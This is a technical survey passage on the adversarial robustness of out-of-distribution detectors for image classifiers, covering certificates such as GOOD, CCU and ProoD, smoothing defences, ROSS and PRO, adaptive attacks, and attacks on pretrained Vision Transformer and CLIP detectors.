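A failed attack on a detector shows only that this particular search failed, and a stronger one may succeed. In *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) attacked published networks that had been trained with ATOM and ACET at a budget of 8/255. They used a stronger mix of searches than earlier tests, which had found nearly perfect AUROCs under attack, and a smaller budget of 0.01, or about 2.6/255. The CIFAR-10 network trained with ATOM had an AUROC of only 14.4% against attacked CIFAR-100 images. The CIFAR-10 network trained with ACET still had an AUROC of 80.5%, but the CIFAR-100 network trained with ACET fell to 0.2% against attacked CIFAR-10 images.

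A certificate replaces the search with a proof. For an OOD image x and a budget ε, it is a number B(x) such that

confidence(x + δ) ≤ B(x) for every δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

If B(x) is below the detector's threshold, the detector rejects x and every altered version of it within the budget. The true worst-case confidence lies between the highest value an attack has found and B(x).

The same holds for AUROCs. Using the bounds in place of the OOD images' confidences gives a guaranteed AUROC. The AUROC under the best possible attack is at least this figure and at most the AUROC under an actual attack.

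Researchers have proved useful upper bounds on confidence for some images and small perturbation budgets. On harder datasets, the bounds are still too weak to protect a detector at the usual threshold.

### Passing intervals through a network

Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein introduced GOOD (guaranteed out-of-distribution detection) in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*. It relies on interval bound propagation, which starts with a lower and an upper limit for every pixel and calculates limits for every unit in the network, layer by layer. For a layer with weights W and constants b, the limits are

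upper = ReLU( W⁺ · upper_prev + W⁻ · lower_prev + b )

lower = ReLU( W⁺ · lower_prev + W⁻ · upper_prev + b )

where W⁺ keeps only the positive weights, W⁻ keeps only the negative ones, and "prev" marks the limits from the layer before. A unit is largest when the inputs with positive weights are high and those with negative weights are low.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values of 0.5 and 0.2, and the budget is 0.1. The first pixel can then lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6, and the second from 0.1 to 0.3. A layer with two units computes

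h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The limits for h₁ are 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5 and 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. For h₂, they are 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. All four are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged.

If h₁ and h₂ are the logits of two classes, the first class can lead by at most 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which limits its confidence to 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or 69%. The second class can't lead, so its confidence is at most 50%. The certificate for this image is therefore 69%, compared with a confidence of 60% before any change.

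The true maximum is a little lower. The first class leads by h₁ − h₂ = 2x₂, which can't exceed 0.6, so its confidence can't exceed 65%. The interval method's bound is higher because it combines h₁ = 0.9, which requires the first pixel to be 0.6, with h₂ = 0.1, which requires the same pixel to be 0.4. Errors like this build up over many layers, so GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks.

### From logit differences to a training loss

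In a larger network, the last layer computes the logits from the hidden units h. GOOD bounds the difference between each pair of logits directly, so that anything the two have in common cancels out. If Wₖ and bₖ are the weights and constant for class k, then zₖ − zₗ is at most

Dₖₗ = (Wₖ − Wₗ)⁺ · upper(h) + (Wₖ − Wₗ)⁻ · lower(h) + bₖ − bₗ

The softmax probability of class k equals 1/Σₗ exp(zₗ − zₖ), which gives the certificate

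B(x) = maxₖ 1 / Σₗ exp(−Dₖₗ), with Dₖₖ = 0

One test image, from CIFAR-100, shows a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. A network trained with outlier exposure had low confidence on the original but became overconfident after a barely visible change of at most 0.01 per pixel. For a network trained with GOOD, the certificate proves that no change of up to that size can raise the confidence above 22.7%. This bound corresponds to a limit of about 0.97 on the lead over each of the nine rival classes, if the limit is the same for all of them.

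Minimising B(x) directly causes numerical problems, because the Dₖₗ are enormous early in training. GOOD therefore uses a cruder bound, e^D/K, where D is the largest of the Dₖₗ and K is the number of classes. In the toy example, this bound is e^0.8/2, or 111%, which would be useless as a certificate. But both bounds are lowest when D is zero, so that all logits stay equal throughout the budget. The loss on an outlier is

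log( D²/2 + 1 )

The logarithm stops huge bounds from overwhelming the classification loss. When the bound D is 1,000, the outlier loss is 13.1, and when D is 0.1, it is 0.005. Training also gradually raises the budget and the weight of the outlier loss together. When the full loss applied from the start, the network collapsed to uniform predictions for every input and did not recover.

### Why some outliers get an easier loss

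The auxiliary outliers again came from 80 Million Tiny Images. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein removed the CIFAR images, but other pictures of CIFAR-10 classes remained. If an outlier shows a dog, a network can guarantee low confidence around it only by becoming less confident about dogs in general.

GOOD can avoid this by applying the worst-case loss only to the easier outliers. GOOD₈₀ applies it to the 80% of outliers in each batch with the lowest worst-case loss. For the rest, it uses the same loss with a budget of zero, which controls only the output on the unaltered image. GOOD₁₀₀ applies the worst-case loss to all outliers.

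The table gives the AUROC on unaltered images, the AUROC under attack and the guaranteed AUROC, in that order. FashionMNIST is a set of small pictures of clothing. CCU, explained below, is an earlier method with a different kind of certificate.

| Method | MNIST vs. FashionMNIST, budget 0.3 | SVHN vs. CIFAR-10, budget 0.03 | CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100, budget 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 99.9 / 76.8 / 0 | 100.0 / 62.5 / 0 | 92.4 / 11.0 / 0 |
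| CCU | 100.0 / 76.6 / 0 | 100.0 / 56.8 / 0 | 93.0 / 23.3 / 0 |
| ACET | 100.0 / 98.4 / 0 | 100.0 / 99.5 / 0 | 90.7 / 74.5 / 0 |
| GOOD₈₀ | 99.8 / 90.3 / 55.5 | 100.0 / 95.3 / 91.3 | 85.6 / 48.2 / 42.3 |
| GOOD₁₀₀ | 100.0 / 96.5 / 78.0 | 99.7 / 98.4 / 98.1 | 70.0 / 54.7 / 54.2 |

A guaranteed AUROC of zero means there is no useful proof, but attacks may still fail. ACET did better than GOOD under attack in all three columns, but these figures don't show whether a better search would defeat it.

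The guarantee is excellent on SVHN, because house numbers look so unlike other photographs that the network can be confident about them while being provably unsure about small perturbations of other photographs. On CIFAR-10, GOOD₁₀₀ raised the guaranteed AUROC to 54.2% but reduced the ordinary AUROC to 70.0%, well below the 84.3% for plain training. GOOD₈₀ is a compromise, with a guaranteed AUROC of 42.3%. This makes it provably more robust than outlier exposure, which falls to 11.0% under attack, but it is still below the 50% expected from random scores.

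Good results on unaltered images don't ensure good certificates. An MNIST network trained with GOOD₁₀₀ separated digits from handwritten letters with an AUROC of 99.0%, although it wasn't trained on letters. Its guaranteed AUROC was 3.3%, perhaps because a change of 0.3 per pixel is large enough to blur the difference between many letters and digits.

GOOD lost little accuracy compared with other training methods on similar networks. GOOD₈₀ classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and outlier exposure 90.7%. But a ResNet-18, which is too deep for the interval bounds, reaches about 95%. On CIFAR-100, Meinke and colleagues could not get GOOD's accuracy above 25%.

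### Guarantees far from the data

CCU (certified certain uncertainty), from Meinke and Hein (2019), in *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know*, builds density estimates into the classifier. Outlier exposure teaches an ordinary network about q(x), the probability that an input is in-distribution, only where there are training examples. CCU calculates q(x) from two explicit density models, one for the ID data and one for the outliers, and mixes the classifier's output with the uniform distribution accordingly. With K classes, the confidence can't exceed

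1/K + (1 − 1/K) · q(x)

Each density model is a sum of 100 Gaussian bumps. Training keeps every bump in the outlier model at least twice as wide as the widest bump in the ID model. Far from the data, the ID density therefore shrinks faster than the outlier density, so q(x) approaches zero and the output becomes uniform. This removes the overconfidence that the ReLU theorem predicts for ordinary networks.

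Suppose there are ten classes and each model is a single Gaussian centred on 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for ID inputs and 2 for outliers. If ID inputs and outliers are equally common, the upper limit on confidence is 70% at the centre, 16% at a distance of 3 and just over 10% at a distance of 5.

CCU can also certify a whole region. The limit for all points within a distance R of x is calculated as if x were R closer to every ID bump and R further from every outlier bump. In the example, the limit is 15% for all points within a distance of 1 from the point at 5.

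Meinke and Hein tested this around images of uniform noise. They found the largest region around each image in which CCU guaranteed a confidence of at most 1.1 times the minimum, then attacked other detectors within the same regions. For CIFAR-10, outlier exposure had an AUROC of 98.8% on the original noise and 0.0% after the attack. ACET's AUROC was still 99.9% after the attack, but on CIFAR-100 the attack fooled it for 3.5% of the noise images. The attack never fooled CCU, as guaranteed.

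The bump models are too crude to separate photographs of cats from those of chimpanzees, so CCU gives no useful bounds for such images. It also measures distance in a way that depends on the data, and converting this into a per-pixel limit makes the certified region far too small. This explains the zeros for CCU in the table above. At the budgets used there, its bounds even on uniform noise exceeded the highest confidence on any ID test image.

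### Keeping the accuracy

ProoD, from Meinke and colleagues, combines the structure of CCU with the interval bounds of GOOD. It trains a small network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability d(x) that an input is in-distribution. A separate classifier of any design gives class probabilities p(k|x). The combined output is

fₖ(x) = d(x) · p(k|x) + (1 − d(x)) / K

No class probability can exceed 1, so the confidence within the budget is at most

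1/K + (1 − 1/K) · max d(x + δ)

Only the discriminator needs interval bounds, and it has a single output instead of one logit per class. With ten classes, if d(x + δ) is at most 20%, the combined confidence is at most 28%, even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain.

This largely avoids the loss of accuracy. Mixing in the uniform distribution doesn't change the predicted label, and the classifier can be as deep as necessary. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's accuracy was 94.99%, compared with 94.91% for outlier exposure.

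The discriminator is trained first, on ordinary ID images and worst-case interval bounds for outliers. The method then adds a constant to the discriminator's logit, because training on worst-case outliers makes d(x) low even for ID images. Finally, the classifier is trained with the outlier exposure loss on the combined output, while the discriminator's weights stay fixed. A higher constant improves detection on unaltered images but weakens the guarantee. On CIFAR-10, the constant was 3. If an outlier's logit had an upper bound of −1, adding 3 would raise the guaranteed limit on confidence from 34% to 89%.

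The table gives the AUROC on unaltered images, the AUROC under attack and the guaranteed AUROC, the last two with a budget of 0.01. The animal classifier distinguishes nine groups of ImageNet animals.

| ID vs. OOD | Outlier exposure | ProoD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs. CIFAR-100 | 91.1 / 0.9 / 0 | 89.8 / 46.8 / 46.1 |
| CIFAR-10 vs. SVHN | 97.3 / 0.0 / 0 | 98.3 / 54.1 / 53.3 |
| CIFAR-100 vs. SVHN | 92.3 / 0.0 / 0 | 91.5 / 19.8 / 19.7 |
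| Animals vs. flowers | 96.9 / 0.2 / 0 | 96.9 / 58.0 / 57.5 |
| Animals vs. cars | 99.9 / 1.8 / 0 | 99.9 / 66.2 / 65.7 |

For ProoD, the guaranteed figure is less than a point below the figure under attack. The true worst case lies between the two, so for the same network, a stronger attack or a better proof technique could change either figure by less than a point.

That also means the low figures reflect a real weakness to attack. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the attacks got at least 99.7% of the OOD images accepted in all five tests. Meinke and colleagues acknowledge that no current method gives a useful guarantee at such a threshold. ProoD therefore detects unaltered OOD images about as well as outlier exposure does, but at the usual threshold it gives almost no protection against an attacker.

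The discriminator alone gives better guarantees, but it is a poor detector. With animals as in-distribution data, it provably accepts at most 64% of car images under attack. Without an attack, it still accepts 52%, while outlier exposure accepts none.

One further experiment suggests that a detector can be robust even when interval bounds can't prove it. Meinke and colleagues took a CIFAR-10 classifier adversarially trained on ID images and attacked it at a budget of 0.01. Its AUROC against CIFAR-100 was 75.3%, far above ProoD's 46.8%, but its accuracy dropped to 87.35%. Adding the discriminator left the attacked AUROC almost unchanged, and the AUROC that interval bounds could guarantee was only 14.3%.

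ProoD does guarantee low confidence far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the features it receives can't be negative because they come from a ReLU. As an input is scaled up, growing features push the logit down without limit, so d(x) approaches zero and the confidence approaches 1/K. The proof requires at least one feature to keep growing, and a search found no direction in which this fails.

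### Limiting how fast the score can change

Interval bounds follow each unit through the network, while other certificates limit the slope of the final score. If the slope is at most 1, moving the image a distance of ε changes the score by at most ε. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses networks with this property. An attacker who lowers the ID score and raises the OOD score can close a gap of at most 2ε, so the guaranteed AUROC can be computed from the unattacked scores alone. *Scalable, Explainable and Provably Robust Anomaly Detection with One-Step Flow Matching* (2025) proves a similar limit of (L + 1)ε for its anomaly score, where L is the largest slope of the network, so the limit is useful only if L is small.

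Randomised smoothing can limit the slope of almost any network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of an image and averages the outputs. *Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) used this to limit how far an attacker could reduce the average confidence in the predicted class. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, applied it in the other direction, to limit how far an attacker could raise the confidence on an OOD image. Their proof shows that the averaged output G satisfies

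G(x + δ) ≤ G(x) + √(2/π) · ‖δ‖ / σ

where ‖δ‖ is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. With σ = 0.12, an average confidence of 15% can't rise above 35% if the change has a length of at most 0.03.

This is a very small change. A budget of 0.01 per pixel value allows a change of length 0.55 (0.01 × √3,072) on a CIFAR image, and the formula then adds 3.7 to a probability that can't exceed 1. More noise would reduce the amount added, but it would also make the images harder to recognise.

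Franco and colleagues state their theorem only for images with an average confidence above 50%, which excludes most of the images a detector should reject. The slope limit has no such restriction. In their experiments, they gave images without a certificate a score of 0, as if the detector had rejected them with complete certainty. Their "guaranteed" AUROCs for Euclidean changes are therefore not guarantees in the sense used here, and they can't be compared with those of GOOD or ProoD. ATOM has 97.2% on that measure but only 44.7% under an actual attack with a pixel budget of 0.01.

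### Denoising before classifying

Noise reduces the accuracy of a classifier trained on clean images. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) therefore adds the noise, removes it with a pretrained diffusion model and passes the result to an unchanged classifier. In DISTRO, Franco and colleagues put such a denoiser in front of ProoD's classifier and kept ProoD's discriminator.

At a pixel budget of 0.01, DISTRO's average AUROC under attack on CIFAR-10 was 83.2%, compared with 64.2% for ProoD. The guaranteed AUROC was nearly the same, 59.5% for DISTRO and 59.6% for ProoD, because the guarantee comes entirely from the discriminator they share. Part of DISTRO's advantage under attack may not be real, because its denoiser adds randomness to the gradients, which makes standard attacks less effective. With all the methods retrained on the same network design and outliers, the gap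 shrank to seven points.

A denoiser can also change other kinds of output. The original tests of this defence covered only classification, so *Beyond Classification* (2025) evaluates it on other tasks and at different noise levels.

Smoothing takes a lot of computation because it estimates the average by sampling. Franco and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies of each image and accepted a 0.1% chance that the certificate was wrong. According to *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026), smoothing still seems to scale to larger datasets and models better than exact verification. The paper proposes replacing most certificates with a test that takes less computation and is calibrated to rarely approve an input that the real certificate would not. The test controls only the average error rate, so it doesn't prove anything about an individual image.

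Exact methods can map which inputs a network will accept, but only for tiny problems. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) divides the two-dimensional input space of a small network into certified outliers, certified non-outliers and a region in between. One of the two approximations took 6.9 seconds on an ordinary processor. By comparison, a CIFAR image has 3,072 dimensions.

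### What a certificate leaves out

Each certificate covers one kind of change to the input, up to a fixed size. The CIFAR-10 ProoD network, trained at a budget of 0.01, still had a guaranteed AUROC of 39.2% against CIFAR-100 at 8/255, down from 46.1%. Rotations and other kinds of change need their own proofs. For example, *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) extends smoothing to anomaly detection in time series, using a distance that allows for stretching and shifting in time.

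GOOD and ProoD also leave ID images vulnerable to inlier attacks and ordinary adversarial attacks. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure.

Some OOD images have no useful certificate because the network is already confident about them, or because they resemble a known class so closely that a small change could turn them into real examples of it. An average over a test set does not reveal these images, and an attacker can start from one of them.

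The proof covers changes to the original OOD image, but a deployed detector receives only the altered version. If an image gets high confidence, the operator can't tell whether it is an ID image or an altered OOD image whose original had no useful certificate. Certificates therefore let researchers measure how many known test images are safe, but an operator can't use them to recognise an attack as it happens.

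## Can an existing detector be hardened without retraining?

Adversarial training and interval-based certificates require control over a network's training. An operator who has downloaded a trained classifier can still compute a different detection score from it, or process each image before scoring it. These changes can help, especially against attackers who ignore the detector. But the best of the defences below does only a little better than chance against outlier attacks at the usual perturbation budget of 8/255.

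### A different score is a different target

PGD works on any score that has a usable gradient with respect to the pixels. Confidence has one, but so do energy, GEN and the Mahalanobis score. Lee and colleagues even use this gradient in their own detector. Before scoring an image x with the Mahalanobis score M, they move it to

x + ε · sign(∇M(x))

The step tends to raise the scores of ID images more than those of OOD images. For a CIFAR-10 network, it increased the share of SVHN images caught from 55% to 92%, at a threshold that accepted 95% of ID images. An outlier attack repeats the same step on an OOD image and keeps the result within the budget. Switching from confidence to a feature distance therefore changes the attacker's computation, but an attacker with full access can still carry it out.

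Some feature scores, such as fDBD, are harder to raise than confidence under direct outlier attacks, but fDBD's AUROC was still only 18% at 8/255. Feature scores can also perform poorly against attacks that don't target them. In the *TriScore* tests on ImageNet, three detectors that use feature distances or similar measures had AUROCs 26 to 28 points lower on attacked ID images than on natural OOD images. The two tasks differ, so not all of that gap is due to the attack.

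Keeping the choice of score secret may not help much either. *TriScore* reports an attack on its own detector, and the resulting images often evaded the confidence, energy and GEN scores as well. All these scores come from the same network, so a change that moves one can easily move the others. TriScore combines three scores and gives the most weight to the most abnormal one, so an attacker has to keep all three looking normal. This is harder than fooling one score, but the attack in the paper succeeded in doing it.

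### ODIN and PRO move the image themselves

ODIN, from Liang and colleagues, shifts each image slightly in the direction that raises its confidence. PRO (perturbation-rectified OOD detection), from Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection*, goes in the opposite direction. It repeats

x ← x − ε · sign(∇S(x))

for a few steps and uses the lowest score found along the way, including the original one. (A step can overshoot and raise the score, so the last score isn't always the lowest.)

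Suppose PRO lowers the confidence on an ID image from 97% to 94%, and on an OOD image from 93% to 72%. The gap between them grows from 4 points to 22. PRO relies on this difference in stability. Training makes the output fairly stable around ID images, but nothing in training encourages the same stability around OOD images.

Adversarial training strengthens the effect. If the average worst-case classification loss on ID images is below L, their average worst-case confidence must be above e^−L, but OOD images have no such lower bound. With L = 0.2, for example, the bound for ID images is about 82%.

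On unaltered CIFAR-10 data, PRO raised GEN's AUROC from 90.3% to 91.8% for an ordinary network, and from 92.1% to 95.0% for one known to withstand common image corruptions. Anyone using an ordinary network would have to replace it to get the larger gain. PRO helped less on ImageNet, and Chen, Yeh and colleagues found that the scores of ID images became less stable as the number of classes grew.

Stoica and colleagues tested ODIN and PRO under attack. They argue that ODIN, which raises scores, mainly helps against outlier attacks, while PRO, which lowers them, mainly helps against inlier attacks. The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-100 at 4/255.

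| Score | Inlier attack | Outlier attack |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 32.4 | 21.8 |
| ODIN | 27.8 | 31.4 |
| fDBD | 32.9 | 30.4 |
| fDBD with PRO | 38.8 | 28.4 |

(The paper's text swaps the two ODIN figures. The ones here follow its table, which fits the argument.)

A likely reason is that an attack moves scores so far in one direction that they can't move much further that way. After an inlier attack, the ID images already have low scores, so PRO can't lower them much further, but it still lowers the scores of the unaltered OOD images by the full amount. After an outlier attack, ODIN can't raise the OOD images' scores much further, but it still raises those of the ID images. ODIN also changes the softmax temperature, which may explain part of its difference from plain confidence.

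The pattern has exceptions. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, PRO improved GEN's AUROC by 16 points under outlier attacks and by 10 under inlier attacks. PRO can partly undo an outlier attack by lowering the score again, but probably only if its search is large enough relative to the attack. At 8/255, GEN with PRO had an AUROC of 56% under inlier attacks but 11% under outlier attacks.

### ROSS: noise, a median and a bonus for stability

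Stoica and colleagues designed ROSS to avoid this imbalance by using random noise, which doesn't favour either direction. ROSS can be added to any detection score and works in four steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the image and add different Gaussian noise to each, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, this is about 26/255, more than three times the largest attack budget in the tests.
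2. Compute the original score, such as confidence, for each copy.
3. Find the median m of these scores, and their median absolute deviation d, which is the median distance between the scores and m.
4. Combine m and d into the final score:

S_ROSS = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/d)

Here t is the value that the median exceeds for 95% of held-out ID images, and λ is 0.05. An image with a median below t gets that median as its score. An image with a median above t gets a bonus that grows as d shrinks, so the highest scores go to images whose confidence is both high and stable.

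Suppose t is 0.60, and take five copies instead of 25. An ID image gets confidences of 0.50, 0.78, 0.80, 0.81 and 0.82. The median is 0.80. The distances from it are 0.30, 0.02, 0, 0.01 and 0.02, so d is 0.02, and the single low value has no effect. The score is 0.60 + 0.20 × (1 + 0.05/0.02) = 1.30. An OOD image with confidences of 0.45, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 has the same median, but its d is 0.10, so its score is 0.60 + 0.20 × 1.5 = 0.90.

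The bonus can't change any decision at the usual threshold t, set to accept 95% of ID images, because S_ROSS is above t exactly when the median is. The bonus matters only at stricter thresholds and for measures such as AUROC that cover all thresholds.

Even on unaltered CIFAR-10 data, adding the stability bonus to the median doesn't always help. It raised the AUROC from 83.7% to 84.7% for GEN but lowered it from 87.5% to 84.4% for energy. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, stability alone had AUROCs of 34% and 38% with GEN, so OOD images tended to be more stable than ID images, the opposite of what ROSS assumes. Any protection against attacks may therefore come mostly from taking the median over noisy copies, but the attack tests don't include the median on its own, so this is unconfirmed.

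### What ROSS recovers, and what the noise costs

The table gives AUROCs for CIFAR-10. For the three scores that don't use ROSS, the figures without an attack come from Chen, Yeh and colleagues, who tested ResNet-18 networks from the same benchmark.

| Score | No attack | Outlier attack, 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Inlier attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 89.83 | 57.81 | 25.06 | 3.76 | 27.89 |
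| ROSS-MSP | 84.19 | 77.65 | 69.98 | 52.65 | 52.29 |
| GEN | 90.30 | 56.93 | 24.07 | 3.51 | 26.04 |
| GEN with PRO | 91.79 | 73.01 | 41.28 | 10.54 | 55.99 |
| ROSS-GEN | 84.72 | 78.78 | 71.62 | 54.32 | 56.85 |

ROSS does about equally well against both kinds of attack, as intended. At 2/255, it keeps most of its ability to detect OOD images. At 8/255, ROSS-MSP has an AUROC of 52.65%, which is almost 49 points better than confidence but still close to chance. The best version, which uses fDBD, reached 58.8%. On CIFAR-100, every version scored below 45% under outlier attacks at this budget. HALO, which requires adversarial training, kept about 80% on CIFAR-10 in separate tests that attacked it directly.

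The amount of noise determines how much ordinary detection ROSS gives up. These are the AUROCs of ROSS-GEN on CIFAR-10:

| Noise | No attack | Outlier attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.15 | 18.94 |
| 0.05 | 89.55 | 43.85 |
| 0.1 | 84.72 | 54.32 |
| 0.25 | 58.84 | 50.46 |

With noise of 0.025, the detector works well on unattacked inputs but poorly under attack. With noise of 0.25, an attack lowers the AUROC by only eight points, but it was already not far above 50%. Random scores would have an AUROC of 50% with or without an attack, so a small drop towards 50% isn't evidence of a useful defence. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, the default noise of 0.1 lowers the AUROC by about six points compared with plain GEN. On CIFAR-100, ROSS-GEN had an AUROC of 70% without an attack, about ten points below plain GEN.

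The extra computation may be less of a problem. The network can process all 25 copies in one batch, and on a consumer graphics card the time per image rose only from 9.6 to 11.4 milliseconds. The increase would probably be much larger on a server whose hardware is already fully used, because each image still needs 25 times as many calculations.

### Does the prediction survive harmless changes?

ROSS measures stability under noise, but other changes can be more revealing. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, from October 2026, applied six mild changes to each image: a two-degree rotation, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, a light blur and JPEG compression. Its consistency score averages the share of changes that leave the label the same and one minus the average change in confidence. If five of the six changes keep the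 label and confidence moves by 0.07 on average, the score is (0.83 + 0.93)/2 = 0.88.

The attacks were ordinary PGD attacks on the classifier, not inlier attacks, so they usually raised confidence. The table gives AUROCs, averaged over 14 networks, for separating unaltered CIFAR-10 images from attacked or out-of-distribution ones. "Feature drift" measures how far the six changes move the image's features in the last hidden layer.

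| Score | PGD, 2/255 | PGD, 4/255 | PGD, 8/255 | SVHN | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 37.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 89.0 | 85.3 |
| Consistency, six changes | 82.9 | 80.0 | 72.6 | 84.1 | 84.4 |
| Consistency, noise only | 58.3 | 22.4 | 6.1 | 91.0 | 84.6 |
| Mahalanobis | 72.3 | 80.0 | 87.5 | 88.9 | 80.1 |
| Feature drift | 91.4 | 93.6 | 88.8 | 76.8 | 81.1 |

At a perturbation size of 8/255, confidence was wrong almost every time, while feature drift and the Mahalanobis score still detected most attacks. Blurring or compressing an image can partly remove the attacker's changes, which changes the prediction. The drawback is weaker detection of unaltered OOD images, on which feature drift did worse than plain confidence.

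Consistency under noise alone had an AUROC of only 6.1% at 8/255, so these attacked images were more stable under faint noise than ordinary ones. This could be a problem for ROSS, which adds a bonus for stability under noise. ROSS uses ten times as much noise, which may well disturb attacked images more, but the result shows that instability under noise isn't a reliable sign of an attack.

These attacks were not designed to evade the consistency check. A further attack on four of the networks also tried to keep the new label stable under the six changes. At 8/255, weighting stability heavily cut the consistency score's AUROC to 5%, but only 9% of those attacks changed the label. With a lighter weighting, 86% changed the label, and the AUROC was 67%, compared with 76% for the plain attack. This version was therefore slightly harder to detect than the plain attack but changed the label less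 often. The study used one attack objective with 20 steps and does not claim robustness against stronger attacks.

The trade-off between confidence and stability may be easier to overcome for an attacker who starts with an OOD image. An attacker who starts with a photograph of a cat has to move it out of the "cat" region, where the prediction is stable, and into another stable region nearby. An OOD image has no correct label, so the attacker can push it deeper into whichever class is closest, which could raise confidence and stability together.

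### Hidden gradients and adaptive attacks

A defence can make PGD fail without removing the perturbations PGD searches for. JPEG compression, for example, rounds numbers, so a tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the result the same and the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this by running the real compression but calculating the gradient as if compression had returned the image unchanged. This technique is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and the consistency study's adaptive attack used it.

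Randomness also makes gradients less reliable, because the gradient for one noisy copy of an image may point in a poor direction for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this by averaging the gradient over many random draws before each step. An adaptive attack uses whichever of these techniques the defence requires, and targets the whole detector rather than one part.

An attacker can calculate a gradient for ROSS, although Stoica and colleagues argue that it is inherently resistant to gradient-based attacks because it doesn't use gradients to compute its score. With 25 copies, the median is the score of the middle copy, so it has the same gradient as that copy's score.

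In their main tests, Stoica and colleagues attacked the original score on the image without noise instead of using this gradient, then tested ROSS on the resulting images. The table for ROSS-MSP therefore shows how well an attack on plain confidence carries over to ROSS, and an attack on ROSS itself could do more damage. They defend this choice by arguing that the original score gives precise gradients, while EOT's estimates are noisy. According to earlier work they cite, EOT has no advantage unless the noise is 0.5 or more.

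The only adaptive test was an EOT attack on ROSS at 4/255 with five noisy samples. It was weaker than the ordinary attack, leaving ROSS's AUROC about three points higher. This is poor evidence that ROSS is secure. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack, so a good adaptive attack should do at least as well. Five samples may have been too few to give a useful gradient.

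They also report that attacks without access to gradients couldn't reliably degrade ROSS at budgets up to 8/255, but they give no figures. PGD on the original score had already found perturbations within that budget that brought ROSS close to chance. The other attacks missed these perturbations, so their failure is little evidence that ROSS is robust. The AUROCs of 52% to 59% at 8/255 are therefore upper limits on how well ROSS would do against the best possible attack.

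The same standard applies to *TriScore*'s proposal to make the rule that combines its three scores random or non-differentiable. This would hide the gradient from ordinary PGD, but the detector would be more secure only if it also withstood BPDA and EOT.

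## Do large pretrained models and language models share the weakness?

Large pretrained image models share the weakness. It is still unclear whether language models do, because researchers have tested text detectors on natural inputs and existing attack prompts, but rarely against an attacker who targets the detector itself.

### An attack on pretrained image detectors

By 2021, detectors built on large pretrained networks could separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 98%, compared with roughly 96% for humans. Fort (2022) attacked four such detectors in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*. Three used a Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes and then fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The fourth used CLIP. Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 images step by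 step to make each detector accept them, and measured the AUROC at a budget of 1/255.

| Detector | No attack | Outlier attack, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence (MSP) | 94.3 | 27.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 98.0 | 41.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 97.1 | 71.8 |
| CLIP with class names | 94.7 | below 10 |

The relative Mahalanobis score subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the ID data. It held up best here, but its advantage nearly vanished on house numbers, where its AUROC fell from 97.2% to 43.2%. Averaging the relative scores of two networks also helped. Under attack, the pair had an AUROC of 78.6%, compared with about 69% for each network alone. (The paper prints the pair's loss as 9 points, but its own AUROCs give 19.)

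Much of the attack's effect came from image size. The Vision Transformer takes images 384 pixels square, so Fort enlarged the CIFAR images and attacked the enlarged versions, which have 144 times as many pixel values. When Fort restricted the attack to changing the original 32-pixel image, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell only to 93.1%. This fits the explanation that many tiny changes add up. The weakness still matters in practice, though, because someone who uploads an ordinary photograph can change it at full size.

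### Detecting images with words

CLIP has an image network and a text network, trained to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. To make a classifier, the operator writes a prompt such as "a photo of a cat" for each class and uses the cosine similarity between the image and each prompt as that class's logit. The largest softmax probability can then serve as the detection score. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024) calls such detectors "zero-shot" if they use no ID images, and traces the idea to a 2021 paper by Fort and others.

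With only the known classes as prompts, this score has the usual softmax problem. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and truck, and a photograph of a teapot has similarities of 0.26, 0.22 and 0.20. At a temperature τ of 0.02, the confidence in "cat" is 84%. Many detectors therefore add labels for things outside the known classes:

S(x) = exp(s_best/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/τ)

Here s_best is the highest similarity to a known class, and the sum runs over the known classes and the OOD labels. If the operator adds "teapot" and its similarity is 0.30, the score drops to 12%.

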